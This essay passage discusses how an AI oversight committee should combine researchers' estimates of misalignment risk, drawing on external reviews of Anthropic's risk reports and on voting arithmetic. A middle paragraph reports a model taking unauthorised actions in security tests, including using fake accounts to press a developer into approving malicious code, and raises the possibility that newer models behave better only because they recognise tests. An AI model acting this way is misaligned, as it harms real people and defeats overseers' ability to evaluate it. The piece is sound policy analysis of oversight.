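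Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

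Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low but explained it differently, which a vote on the risk would not have shown. If the models are safe because their training worked, stronger models trained in the same way might be safe too. But if they are safe because they are too weak to do great harm, that protection disappears as they improve. OpenBrain has already lost it, because Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its Oversight Committee would need to ask the researchers why they think a model is safe, as well as whether they do.

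Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the wider access the company has since offered evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Three people reading one document identified which parts of the argument mattered most, which is encouraging for newcomers who can't yet run their own experiments.

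A deeper assessment takes much more work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. In a month, ten people have enough working time for one such assessment and fifty have enough for seven, but interviews and follow-up questions would make it hard to finish any of them that quickly.

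METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, even with that access, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times rather than 2.

Small differences in such estimates can matter a great deal when a company has set a threshold. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private version was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought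 the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Experts can also agree about what a model did and disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 security tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might have improved the newer models, or they might have realised they were being tested.

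Another forty people reading the same transcripts might not settle that question. They could contribute more by designing an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, which OpenBrain's AIs could then run within hours. Designing such experiments is probably the best use of people who disagree.

### Who makes the decision?

Some disagreements would remain, and OpenBrain couldn't resolve them by deferring to whichever expert sounded most confident. *AI 2027* warns that some expert will call almost anything safe. Adding people makes such an expert easier to find. If each expert independently had a 5 percent chance of endorsing an unsafe plan, the chance that at least one would endorse it would be 40 percent with ten experts and 92 percent with fifty.

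Letting any single expert block a plan would stop too many good ones. If each expert had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a good plan, fifty experts would block it 92 percent of the time, and 350 would almost always block it.

A majority vote avoids both problems but ignores how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose wrongly approving Safer-2 would be twenty times as bad as delaying it needlessly. OpenBrain should then approve it only if the chance that it is misaligned is below about 5 percent (1 in 21). If every researcher put that chance at 20 percent, all of them would vote that the model was probably aligned, yet OpenBrain should still wait. The committee therefore needs to see the researchers' estimates, with the main reasons for the highest and lowest ones.

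Fifty people could argue over those reasons in one room, but with 350, OpenBrain would need smaller groups to examine separate parts of the safety case and a panel to combine their findings. The panel would have to report minority views as well as the average. Otherwise the committee wouldn't hear the independent views that made the larger group valuable.

In the scenario, the researchers can only advise. After the November merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and all of them must approve any change to the AIs' written rules. The committee reserves no seats for alignment researchers. Gyges makes a similar complaint about METR, whose authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

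More researchers would therefore give the committee better advice without making it more likely to listen. In January, while it still had time to think, the committee could promise to pause if the researchers' average estimate of misalignment rose above an agreed level. Without such a promise, the alignment team members who beg for more time in April have no commitment to hold the committee to.
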